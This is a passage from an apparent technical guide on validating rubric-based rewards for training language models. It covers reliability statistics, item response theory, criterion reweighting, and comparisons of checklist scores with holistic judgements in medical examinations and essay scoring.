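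Suppose, as in the earlier two-part model, that quality is A + B, where A is coverage and B is accuracy. A narrow rubric has ten criteria, all on coverage, and each pair correlates at 0.3, so its alpha is 3/3.7 = 0.81. A developer then replaces five of the coverage criteria with accuracy criteria. Criteria on the same part still correlate at 0.3, but criteria on different parts correlate at 0.1. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are within a part and 25 are across parts, so the average correlation is (20 × 0.3 + 25 × 0.1)/45 = 0.189, and alpha falls to 0.70.

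To see which total is closer to quality, we can treat each verdict as √0.3 times the part it measures, plus independent noise, with verdicts and parts scaled to a variance of 1. Two criteria on the same part then correlate at √0.3 × √0.3 = 0.3, as required. The cross-correlation of 0.1 implies that parts A and B correlate at 0.1/0.3 = 1/3, so A + B has a variance of 2 + 2/3 = 8/3.

The two totals have the same covariance with quality. For the narrow rubric it is 10√0.3 × 4/3 = 7.30, and for the broad one 5√0.3 × 8/3 = 7.30. But their variances differ. A total's variance is 10 (one for each criterion) plus twice the sum of the pairwise correlations, which gives 37 for the narrow rubric and 27 for the broad one. The correlations with quality are therefore

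$$\frac{7.30}{\sqrt{37 \times 8/3}} = 0.74 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{7.30}{\sqrt{27 \times 8/3}} = 0.86$$

The narrow total varies more because it measures coverage ten times over. Alpha counts this repetition as consistency, but it adds nothing about accuracy. Writing more criteria of the same kind doesn't solve the problem:

| Rubric | Alpha | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 criteria on coverage | 0.81 | 0.74 |
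| 20 criteria on coverage | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 100 criteria on coverage | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 5 on coverage, 5 on accuracy | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The correlation can't exceed 0.82, however many coverage criteria the developer adds. Alpha slightly understates the broad rubric's reliability. Cronbach advised dividing a test with distinct subtests before applying the formula, and doing so raises the broad rubric's figure to 0.74, still below 0.81.

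The result also depends on how much accuracy matters. If accuracy counted for less than about half as much as coverage, the narrow rubric would be the better measure. The verdicts can't show how much accuracy should count, because that is part of the construct's definition.

The psychologist Jane Loevinger named this kind of conflict the *attenuation paradox* in 1954. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, quotes her conclusion that "Reliability is paradoxical" and traces the idea to work in the 1940s by Harold Gulliksen and Ledyard Tucker. In their version, the paradox arises even though the test covers everything it is meant to measure. Tucker imagined a test of one ability whose items were all equally difficult and perfectly reliable. Anyone who passed one item would pass them all, so everyone would score either zero or full marks, and the test could not distinguish people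 within either group. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, replied that an ordinary correlation was the wrong measure of validity here. With a curvilinear correlation, the paradox remained, but over a smaller range. In the rubric example, higher reliability lowers validity for a different reason, because the consistent criteria all measure the same half of the target.

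Routine item analysis can also make a rubric more reliable but worse at measuring quality. Suppose a rubric has nine criteria on coverage and one on accuracy. Each coverage criterion correlates at 0.48 with the total of the others, but the accuracy criterion correlates at only 0.16, so it looks like a bad item. Deleting it raises alpha from 0.78 to 0.79 but lowers the correlation with quality from 0.77 to 0.73. A criterion with a low correlation may be vague or misgraded, or it may be the only one covering its part of the construct, and someone has to read it to find out which.

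### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

*Item response theory* gives more detail about each criterion. It treats every item on a test as evidence about a hidden quantity, such as a pupil's ability. An item's *difficulty* is the level of ability at which a person has an even chance of passing it. Its *discrimination* is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability around that level.

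Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply this to rubric rewards and call the method Rubric Response Theory. The hidden quantity is the quality *z* of one response. The probability that response *i* meets criterion *j* is

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j\,(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where *b* is the criterion's difficulty, *a* is its discrimination (always positive) and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and new verdicts update it as the policy changes. The reward is no longer the sum of the points. Instead, it is the value of *z* that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior belief that quality follows a normal distribution around zero.

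In an invented example, three answers about the two medicines each meet two of three criteria. Each criterion has a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1.

| Answer | Gives a daily maximum (difficulty −1) | Names a group who should avoid ibuprofen (difficulty 0) | Says when to see a doctor (difficulty 1) | Score with equal points | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
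| P | met | not met | met | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Q | met | met | not met | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| R | not met | met | met | 0.67 | 0.25 |

When all criteria carry equal points, the three answers tie, so GRPO gets no training signal from the differences between them. The model ranks R last because failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of a weak answer than failing a harder one.

Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four datasets and measured the percentage of rubric criteria its responses met. With their method, the average was 1.7 percentage points higher than with GRPO on the points total. Two other policies showed little difference, at −0.2 points for Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from a single training run. The method also produced shorter responses for all three policies. That may be an improvement for readers, but the percentage of criteria met can't show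 whether the responses lost anything the rubrics omit.

The same model can reduce the number of criteria the grader has to check. A verdict is most informative when the criterion's difficulty is close to the response's quality, because the result is then hard to predict. Yazdani and colleagues had the grader check the most informative criteria first and stop after half the rubric. On the medical and science datasets, this cut requests to the grader by 49% and shortened each training step by about a quarter. The average score stayed within 0.1 points of GRPO with full judging, but the shortened check lost nearly all of the gain from the new reward. A criterion that almost every response passes, such as staying below the maximum dose, adds little information and may often go unchecked, so the grader could miss a rare dangerous answer, and the average score might not show it.

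All of this assumes that one shared quality drives the verdicts. Each criterion must become more likely to pass as quality rises, and verdicts must be independent of one another once quality is known. Yazdani and colleagues tested the second condition and found that estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. The rest was concentrated in criteria with similar wording. This supports the model as a summary of what the criteria share, although they share little. When they predicted a verdict from a response's other verdicts, Yazdani and colleagues ranked passing responses above failing ones on the same criterion 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A plain average of the other verdicts did equally well.

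The assumption fits poorly when a rubric's criteria trade off against each other. If longer answers meet more of the content criteria but fail the concision criterion, the model can't give concision a negative discrimination, so it will probably treat that criterion as uninformative. Yazdani and colleagues suggest using several quality targets for rubrics with explicit trade-offs. This could keep a second part of the construct from being discounted, provided the rubric has criteria for it.

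No version of the model can recover a part of the construct that no criterion covers. The estimate depends only on the verdicts and on parameters that are the same for every response to the prompt, so two responses with identical verdicts get identical rewards, even if one gives the maximum dose as 4 grams and the other as 8 grams. Yazdani and colleagues also prove that a response always scores higher than another if it meets all the same criteria and at least one more. In the original example, the long answer met all five criteria and the short answer met four. Rubric Response Theory would therefore score the long answer higher, despite its dangerous dose, whatever difficulties and discriminations it estimated.

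### Reweighting criteria by what they separate

A simpler approach keeps the points total but gives more weight to criteria that currently distinguish one response from another. In *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) sampled groups of responses from two untrained policies. On about half of all criteria, the responses in a group either all passed or all failed. The same was true of about half of the criteria with the highest weights. How important people considered a criterion was essentially unrelated to whether it separated the responses.

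The method POW3R multiplies each criterion's weight by a factor that depends on how much the verdicts vary across responses. On the hard subset of HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 32.7 when trained with POW3R and 29.6 when trained with fixed weights. Adjusting weights this way risks undervaluing an important criterion on which all current responses get the same verdict. Suppose "Stays within the safe maximum dose" is worth 4 points and "Says when to see a doctor" is worth 3, and every current response gives a safe dose. A method that set weights only by how much verdicts vary would reduce the dose criterion's weight to zero, which has the same effect as deleting it.

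Tyagi and colleagues guard against this by keeping the factor between 0.67 and 1.5 and by fixing the total weight of each category of criteria, such as truthfulness. These limits prevent the worst outcome, but the order of importance can still change. If the two criteria belong to the same category, the weight of the dose criterion could fall to the equivalent of 2.7 points while the weight of the advice about a doctor rises to 4.5. A response with good advice and a dangerous dose would then score higher than one with a safe dose and no advice, until the weights adjusted.

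If all the responses get the same score on a criterion, changing its weight can't help distinguish them. *RuACT* (2026) reports that this was true of 61% of the observations in a medical training run. When every response met a criterion, a separate judge scored how well each one met it and found differences in 71% of cases. The method splits such a criterion into more specific ones and keeps those that distinguish the current responses. This could help with some omissions. For example, splitting "Gives a daily maximum for paracetamol" might well produce "Gives the correct daily maximum". But the model that proposes the new criteria works from the prompt and the original criterion, so it is unlikely to propose one that requires a warning about cold remedies.

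Research on combining criteria often treats the rubric as the truth. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied graders that return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. The gap between such a grader's scores for passes and failures may be wider on one criterion than on another, in which case equally weighted criteria have unequal influence. Using the true verdicts to equalise the criteria lowered the share of response groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3% for one grader on one dataset. A correct ranking here orders responses by the number of listed criteria they meet, so a method could score perfectly on this measure and still reproduce every omission in the rubric.

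### Agreement with human scores

Developers often validate a grader by comparing its scores with human ones. When people use the same narrow rubric as the model, agreement is evidence only about grader error. For example, two doctors who applied the five-criterion rubric to the long answer would also give it 1.00. Tyagi and colleagues report that their graders gave the same verdict as a stronger reference model 91% to 94% of the time. This result is useful, but it is also evidence only about grader error.

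Human raters and a scoring program can also agree closely because both respond to something irrelevant. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) points out that a program considering only essay length can agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other. The paper concludes that agreement on single essays is not enough to validate a scoring program, and prefers comparisons with other measures of writing.

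*Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays* (Lee, Gentile and Kantor, 2008) shows how strongly essay length can be related to scores meant to measure different things. Human raters scored 465 essays on each of two topics from an English test for non-native speakers, giving separate scores for development, organisation, vocabulary, sentence variety, grammar and mechanics. An overall score from human raters correlated with word count at about 0.9. The researchers then recalculated the correlations between traits with length held constant.

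| Pair of traits | Correlation, topics 1 and 2 | With length held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.84, 0.81 | 0.39, 0.25 |
| Development and vocabulary | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.35, 0.25 |
| Sentence variety and grammar | 0.88, 0.89 | 0.67, 0.69 |
| Organisation and grammar | 0.74, 0.71 | 0.25, 0.15 |

Across all the pairs, the correlations fell from a range of 0.66–0.89 to a range of 0.15–0.69. By the formula above, the six trait scores on the first topic have an alpha of 0.95, which would drop to 0.77 with length held constant. A high alpha can therefore partly reflect a feature that affects every criterion.

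This doesn't prove that the raters were rewarding padding. Students who know more English can write more in the time allowed, so holding length constant also removes some real differences in skill. The finding is still a reason not to treat six correlated criteria as six independent confirmations of quality. Reliability won't reveal the problem either. Attali (2007), in *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays*, found that weighting e-rater's features equally made its scores significantly less dependent on length without lowering their reliability.

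### Comparing scores with outside signs of quality

A stronger test uses evidence that doesn't come from the rubric or its raters. In *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000) collected such evidence for the writing section of the Graduate Record Examinations, an American graduate admissions test. Prospective students wrote essays under test conditions, handed in two pieces of coursework, and reported their grades and experience of writing. The main analysis covers about 900 people who wrote one essay on an issue and one criticising an argument.

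E-rater did reasonably well by the usual standard of agreement with human readers. On a six-point scale, its scores were within one point of a human reader's 94% of the time, while two human readers were that close to each other 99% of the time. E-rater and human readers differed more in how strongly their scores correlated with outside signs of writing skill.

| Outside sign of writing skill | Two human readers | E-rater |
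|---|---|---|
| Coursework, graded by trained essay readers | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Grades in courses that required a lot of writing | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Students' comparison of their writing with their peers' | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Reported success with various kinds of writing | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Coursework, graded by the students' professors | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Accomplishments, such as a published letter | 0.07 | 0.09 |

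All the correlations are low, partly because the outside measures are themselves unreliable. The two coursework samples together have an estimated reliability of 0.57, so even a perfect measure of the writing skill they reflect could correlate with them at only about √0.57 = 0.75. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation with coursework to 0.50 for the human readers and 0.32 for e-rater, which is still a substantial difference.

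Omitting part of writing skill could explain e-rater's weaker results, and Powers and colleagues list it as a possible cause. But e-rater also gave fewer very high or very low scores, and the researchers had about half the usual number of essays to train it on each topic. The comparison may also favour the human readers, since trained essay readers graded both the test essays and the coursework. With professors' grades on the same coursework, the gap was only 0.04 and not statistically significant. Course grades did show a clear difference, however, so shared habits among essay readers are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

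For a medical rubric, outside evidence could come from what people do after reading an answer. A developer might ask readers of the two answers how much paracetamol they would take in a day. Readers of the long answer would say 8 grams, which would make the omission obvious even if nobody had written a criterion for it. Such measures are slow and noisy, so they are better suited to occasional audits than to use as a reward.

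### Measuring several traits in several ways

The comparison of trained readers with professors raises a general problem, which is that two scores can agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same method. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the *multitrait-multimethod matrix* to distinguish these two causes. The investigator measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations among the scores.

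This invented matrix shows two traits of medical answers, coverage and accuracy, each measured by two methods. In the first, a model grades the answers using a rubric with criteria labelled "coverage" and "accuracy". In the second, pharmacists check each answer against reference works. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Rubric: coverage | Rubric: accuracy | Pharmacists: coverage | Pharmacists: accuracy |
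|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric: coverage | (0.85) | | | |
| Rubric: accuracy | 0.75 | (0.80) | | |
| Pharmacists: coverage | 0.60 | 0.55 | (0.85) | |
| Pharmacists: accuracy | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | (0.80) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics study, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. The reliabilities should be the highest figures. Two measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when the latter use the same method.

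Accuracy fails this test, because the rubric's accuracy score correlates at only 0.25 with the pharmacists' accuracy score, but at 0.55 with their coverage score and 0.75 with the rubric's own coverage score. The criteria labelled "accuracy" seem to measure coverage, as they would if an answer could meet them by giving a maximum dose, even a wrong one. Noise can't explain the 0.25 correlation, because both accuracy scores are reliable. The rubric's definition of accuracy might instead differ from the pharmacists', so the auditor should read some of the answers on which the two accuracy scores disagree.

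If the rubric had no accuracy criteria, its accuracy row would be missing and its total would be just its coverage score. The auditor could still correlate that total with the pharmacists' accuracy score. The correlation is 0.25, but it falls to 0.09 when the pharmacists' coverage score is held constant. The rubric would therefore track accuracy almost entirely through the link between accuracy and coverage, which training can break.

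Evidence from AI benchmarks suggests that agreement between two measures can depend more on a shared scoring method than on a shared construct. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they tested whether two benchmarks ranked models more similarly when they measured the same concept or when they used the same scoring format. In a regression that distinguished grading by a language model from all other formats, the coefficient was 0.53 for a shared format and −0.06 for a shared concept. Agreement between two rubrics graded by language models is therefore weak evidence that either one covers its construct, so at least one method in the matrix should use something other than language-model grading.

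Desai and colleagues also found that scores on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, seem to reflect the wrong trait. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

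A drawback of using correlations between models to audit a reward is that stronger models tend to do better at everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't remove this general ability. An auditor should therefore calculate the correlation matrix from responses to the same prompt, and repeat the calculation after some training.

The matrix tests only the traits someone has chosen to measure. If no one thinks of accuracy, the pharmacists won't score it, and the matrix will look sound. To find an omission nobody has named, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on a list of traits, such as the readers' choice of dose or a judgement of the whole response.

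## Comparing criterion totals with judgements of the whole response

The rubric for the two medicines gave the long answer 1.00 and the short one 0.85. A pharmacist who read both answers without the rubric would prefer the short one, because the long one recommends a dangerous dose. This disagreement reveals the missing criterion, even though nobody asked the pharmacist about doses. An auditor can look for omissions across many responses by comparing their rubric scores with *whole-response judgements*, which are overall ratings or preferences that people give without the rubric. The auditor then reads the cases where the two disagree.

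Disagreements about the best responses deserve the most attention. Poor responses tend to score badly on any measure, but training pushes a policy towards the top of the rubric's scale, where GRPO has to distinguish between responses that already meet most of the criteria. Suppose rubric totals and quality follow a joint normal distribution and correlate at 0.8 across all responses. Among the 10% of responses with the highest totals, the correlation is only 0.48, because these responses have similar totals but still vary a lot in quality. A rubric that looks accurate on a mixed sample can therefore rank the best responses poorly.

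A low correlation among the top-scoring responses can result from random grader errors as well as from an omission in the rubric. The evidence for an omission comes from reading the disagreements and finding that many have the same cause.

### Experienced doctors and clinical checklists

Medical schools have compared the two kinds of score for decades. In an *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), candidates move between short stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner often fills in a checklist of things the candidate should do and also gives a global rating, an overall judgement of the performance.

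Hodges, Regehr and colleagues tested 14 medical students, 14 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 14 practising family physicians in two 15-minute psychiatric interviews (*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, 1999). The study was a *known-groups comparison*, which checks whether a score rises across groups that should differ in skill. The family physicians received the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores.

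The usual explanation is that experts skip steps that a checklist rewards. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill development, from novice to expert. In their account, a novice doctor collects a lot of information without knowing what will matter. An expert responds to what the patient says, asks fewer questions and reaches a diagnosis sooner.

Suppose a checklist for interviewing a patient with low mood has 20 questions worth a point each. A student asks 17 of them. An experienced doctor learns in the second minute that the symptoms began just after a change of medication, explores this in detail, checks for suicidal thoughts and asks only 10 of the listed questions. The student gets the higher score, although the doctor's interview was better. The checklist has no item for choosing questions well. It also rewards questions that no longer matter,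 which adds construct-irrelevant variance.

RubricHub's 30-criterion rubric for the red foot could have the same effect, because a surgeon's four-sentence answer might serve the patient well but miss most of the 228 points.

Hodges and colleagues' result has other possible explanations. Students have recently practised for examinations and may have learned that examiners reward thoroughness, which practising doctors have no reason to remember. Examiners can also often tell an experienced doctor from a student, so a confident manner might have raised the doctors' global ratings. The study used only two stations, so something unusual about either could have affected the result.

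### Later studies found smaller differences

In 2019, Wood and Pugh re-examined the claim, which they called a doctrine, that rating scales are sensitive to growing expertise in OSCEs and checklists are not. They pointed out that it rested mainly on a study of two psychiatry stations. They analysed three sittings of a nine-station examination for internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years of training. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 of the 27 stations, and only the ratings rose at one. The other 13 fitted neither pattern, so the study is good evidence against a general rule but doesn't show that checklists detect expertise at every station.

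In many comparisons, an examiner who has just completed a checklist may base the global rating on it. An experiment published in 1996 avoided this by having examiners score 39 medical students with checklists at eight stations and give another 57 only a single global rating per station. The two kinds of score were equally reliable and correlated similarly with a multiple-choice test. These results give no reason to think global ratings measure knowledge better, but a multiple-choice test measures little of a student's skill in talking to patients.

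*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) is the largest collection of evidence. It covers 45 studies of simulated tasks, with 1,819 trainees. For each statistic, it combines the results of the studies that reported it.

| Combined result | Checklists | Global rating scales |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
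| Consistency between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Consistency between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Checklists and global scales correlated at 0.76. They usually distinguished levels of training about equally well, but when one did better, it was typically the global scale. Global scales also had higher consistency between items, but this is weaker evidence in their favour than it appears, because a rater may form one impression and repeat it on every item.

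In 39 of the 45 studies, the same rater completed both instruments. Ilgen and colleagues could not estimate how much one rating influenced the other, so the correlation of 0.76 may overstate how closely independent judgements would agree. The global scales also averaged six items, so many were closer to short rubrics than to a single judgement of the whole performance.

Results from an exam for surgeons in training suggest that global ratings can add information even when the same examiner gives both the global rating and the checklist score. Checklist scores alone explained 58% of the variation in candidates' level of training, and adding the global ratings raised this to 71%. Auditors can use the same calculation on a rubric. If the rubric total and judgements of the whole response together predict a known skill level better than the total alone, the total is missing something related to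 skill.

The studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Hodges and colleagues tested practising physicians in psychiatric interviews, where good questions depend on what the patient has just said. Wood and Pugh's most advanced candidates were fourth-year residents, who may still improve mainly by becoming more thorough. Nearly all the studies Ilgen and colleagues reviewed involved technical tasks, such as surgery and resuscitation, where experts have less freedom to skip steps because leaving one out can be dangerous.

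The evidence therefore refutes the claim that checklists in general cannot detect expertise. It doesn't rule out a reversal among the most skilled performers on tasks that call for selection, since few of the later studies tested that combination. Many questions put to a language model call for selection, because a good answer depends on choosing what to leave out. A rubric audit should therefore include responses better than those its writers had in mind.

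The dispute is also partly about what counts as a checklist. In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) argue that critics often assume a long list of minor actions, each marked done or not done. In the final-year examination they studied, a station typically had 13 items. Some covered essential features of the task, and others combined related actions and allowed partial credit. For example, a blood pressure reading within 5% of the correct value earned full credit, and one within 10% earned partial credit.

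Homer and colleagues rescored the examination with equal weights and fewer levels of credit. This changed the pass-fail decision for eight candidates (3%), which they estimate was about 30% of those near the pass mark. The original weights also brought checklist scores closer to the global grades. A total can therefore disagree with a global grade because of poor weights or a lack of partial credit, even when no criterion is missing.

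### Which way the scores disagree

A correlation hides the direction of the disagreements. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, show how to examine it using results from a British medical school. At one station, 230 students received both a checklist result and a global grade:

| | Global grade: clear pass or better | Global grade: borderline or fail |
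|---|---|---|
| Passed the checklist | 166 | 26 |
| Failed the checklist | 9 | 29 |

The two results disagree for 35 students, or 15%. If neither measure were systematically more generous, the disagreements should split about evenly. McNemar's test checks this. With *b* disagreements in one direction and *c* in the other,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(26-9)^2}{26+9} = 8.3$$

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. According to Pell and colleagues, when a surplus of students pass the checklist but don't receive a clear pass, the reason is often a concern that the checklist captures poorly, such as unsafe practice or unprofessional behaviour. They also list other causes, including poor examiner training, unclear instructions and individual examiners who mark unusually.

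The direction of the result depends on how Pell and colleagues treated borderline grades. All 26 students in the top right cell had passed the checklist with a borderline grade, and none had a clear fail. Without the borderline students, the grade and the checklist disagree only for the nine students who received a clear pass but failed the checklist, so the surplus reverses. Pell and colleagues tried several treatments, including leaving the borderline students out, before choosing to count them as not passing. An auditor using this test should decide how to treat ties and uncertain ratings before seeing the results.

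Over four years of examinations, about 15–20% of stations had a substantial mismatch between checklist scores and global grades, a lopsided split among borderline students, or both. The usual statistics did not always reveal these problems. At one station, on a doctor's legal responsibilities after a patient's death, checklist scores and global grades were strongly related, but 25 students passed the checklist without a clear global pass, while only 4 had the opposite result. At another station, 25 students received a clear global pass but failed the checklist, while 8 had the opposite result.

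When a rubric total differs from a good judge's rating, the direction of the difference suggests what is wrong with the rubric. If the total is high and the judge rates the response poorly, the rubric probably fails to penalise something harmful. If the total is low and the judge rates the response highly, the rubric may require things that a good response can leave out. High totals for poor responses are usually more urgent, because training on the rubric reward makes such responses more common.

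### Qualities that nobody lists in advance

The clinical studies compare scores. Sadler (2009) argues more generally, in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, that even if markers made no errors, analytic grading on preset criteria would give many pieces of work a different grade from holistic grading.

The argument concerns open-ended work, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations, where two very different pieces can be equally good. A holistic marker judges the whole piece by whatever stands out, which can include a relevant quality that no criterion names. An analytic marker may notice the same quality but has no criterion under which to credit it. For example, an answer about the two medicines might include a simple timetable for taking them through the day, which makes an accidental double dose less likely. A pharmacist who saw the timetable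 would probably value it, even if they hadn't thought to ask for one.

Sadler makes an exception for work whose criteria cover everything that quality means. An engineering solution, for example, might need only to work, be efficient and handle difficult cases to be good. Some programming tasks are like this, so a developer has less reason to compare criterion scores with overall impressions for those tasks.

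It is hard for Sadler to show that the holistic grade is the better one. The argument assumes that each piece of work has a true level of quality, which Sadler admits begs the question, and Sadler also says there is no independent way to validate teachers' judgements. If one marker rewards the timetable and another thinks it clutters the answer, the holistic method doesn't settle who is right.

Defenders of explicit criteria reply that publishing them makes grading fairer and more consistent, because students know what counts before they start, markers apply the same standards to everyone, and a student can challenge a grade by pointing to a criterion. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined 27 publications that criticised rubrics and found that, with few exceptions, the evidence for the criticisms was "neither direct nor strong".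 Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. This weakens confident claims that rubrics distort grades, though it is not evidence that rubrics are complete.

*Revitalising rubrics*, an article that summarises this review, adds that the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics for feedback instead of final grades. A training reward is much more like a final grade, because the policy learns from the number alone. The fairness argument only partly applies, since a policy has no right to know the criteria in advance. But consistency still matters a great deal, because if a reward changed with whatever each judge happened to notice, the policy would learn partly from noise, and nobody could inspect what the reward favoured.

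These arguments are compatible if a developer uses explicit criteria for training and judgements of whole responses to find what the criteria omit. If Sadler is right that new responses can show relevant qualities that nobody had listed, the developer will need to repeat the comparison as the policy changes. The developer can also combine both scores in the reward, but checking for omissions then requires another judgement that the policy has not trained on.

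### Totals and single ratings from language-model graders

A language model can grade a response by giving a verdict on each criterion or one rating for the whole response. Gunjal and colleagues used each kind of score as a training reward, with the same rubrics. A single rating from a grader that read the rubric produced better policies overall than a weighted sum of the criterion verdicts.

The single rating might have worked better because the grader could give partial credit or weigh the criteria differently for each response. The grader might also have noticed qualities that the rubric omitted. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but the last is less likely because the grader was instructed to rate how well the response satisfies the rubric. A grader that followed this instruction strictly would still give the long answer about the two medicines a high rating, so an audit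 needs a judge who has not seen the criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues also trained policies on ratings given without a rubric. In the experiment on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, the policy scored 23.9% when the grader used in training saw only the prompt and response, and 31.7% when that grader also saw a reference answer. The best policy trained with rubrics scored 35.9%. In the main experiments, a fixed list of four general criteria (correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness) also did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. But HealthBench scores responses with its own rubrics, which may have favoured the policies trained on rubrics.

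In a separate test, Gunjal and colleagues asked graders to score about 3,000 pairs of medical answers. Each pair had a clinician-approved answer and a version that a language model had made worse, for example by removing a warning or adding an inaccuracy. Having the rubric helped graders of every size to score the better answer higher, and helped the smaller ones most. This is evidence that criteria direct a grader's attention to things it would otherwise miss. However, the researchers kept only edits without dangerous advice, so the test excluded cases like the answer that recommends 8 grams of paracetamol.

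RAND, an American research organisation, tested whether splitting a rubric into parts makes graders more accurate. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five designs on four sets of responses that experts had already scored:

- The single-rubric design gives the grader the experts' scoring guide and asks for one score in one request.
- Metaprompting first asks a language model to rewrite the guide in a more detailed and structured form.
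- The list-of-items design asks about each required item in a separate request and adds up the yes-or-no verdicts.
- Criteria decomposition has a language model turn the guide into a hierarchy of smaller criteria, then fits their weights on artificial examples.
- Prompt optimisation uses software to search for instructions that reduce grading errors, again on artificial examples.

The researchers measured how far each grader's scores were from the experts' scores, adjusted for the length of the scale. They used list-of-items on the two sets of biology tasks and decomposition on the other two. The table compares these split designs with the single rubric for GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4o mini, and lower figures mean the scores were closer to the experts'.

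| Responses | GPT-4.1, single rubric | GPT-4.1, split | GPT-4o mini, single rubric | GPT-4o mini, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School students' essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Written biology answers | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Attempts by AI agents to order DNA | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.131 |

Across all five models and four sets of responses, the single rubric had a smaller error than the split design in 17 of 20 comparisons, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance. All three exceptions involved smaller models grading the written biology answers. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to handle many criteria at once. The extra detail from metaprompting raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.436 on the replies to harmful requests, though it made almost no difference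 on the essays.

These results support using one overall score to reproduce expert scores, but they are weaker evidence that overall scores cover more of the construct. Every design began with the experts' guide, so anything missing from the guide was probably also missing from the scores used to check the graders. The form of the experts' scores may also have affected which design did best. For the essays, experts gave a single holistic score from 1 to 6, which suits a grader that does the same. For the written biology answers, experts worked from lists of up to 22 items, and this was the only set on which a split design sometimes did best.

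Decomposition's failure on the replies to harmful requests is more relevant to omissions. The original guide asked how far a reply complied with the request, and a score based on up to nine smaller questions matched the experts much less well than the original guide did. The smaller questions might have left out part of what the experts considered, or the weights might have been wrong. Dev and colleagues suspect that the method fitted its artificial examples too closely. None of the five models was a reasoning model, and all are well behind those available in late 2026, so the exact error rates are weak evidence about current graders.

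### Judges of whole responses have biases too

When a criterion total disagrees with a judgement of the whole response, the judgement may be wrong. Dev and colleagues note that language models acting as judges can favour longer responses, their own outputs, or whichever response comes first. Gunjal and colleagues similarly criticise reward models trained on human preferences, which can learn to reward length and formatting. Human judges may also favour length, since their overall scores for the TOEFL essays correlated closely with word count.

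Language models judging without a rubric also made many mistakes on the misleading pairs in RubricBench. If an auditor had checked the human rubrics against these models' preferences, many of the disagreements would have come from the models' errors.

Whole-response judgements can also leave things out. A reader who doesn't know the maximum dose of paracetamol may prefer the long answer for its neat headings, and so agree with the faulty rubric. *Comparing scoring instruments for the performance assessment of professional competencies* (Smee, 2007) raises the related concern that a general rating scale may represent expertise too narrowly in clinical examinations. A language model's rating of "helpfulness" could be too narrow in the same way if the model takes helpfulness to mean thoroughness. Agreement between a rubric and a judge is therefore weak evidence that the rubric is complete.

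The objection is a good reason not to treat the judge's preference as the correct answer. It matters less if the judge's job is to suggest what the criteria might be missing. For that, the judge has to give a reason that someone else can compare with the definition of the construct. When a pharmacist prefers the short answer because the other gives a dangerous dose, the auditor can check the dose in a reference book. If the reason is only that one response looks more professional, the auditor can ask whether looking professional is part of what the score should measure.

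Some biases are also easy to test for. The auditor can show a language-model judge each pair in both orders and discard preferences that change. The auditor can test for a preference for length by adding harmless padding to a response and seeing whether its rating rises. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the risk that it will favour its own style. However, judges from different developers can still share a preference for long answers, so experts should check at least some of the pairs.

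### How to run the comparison

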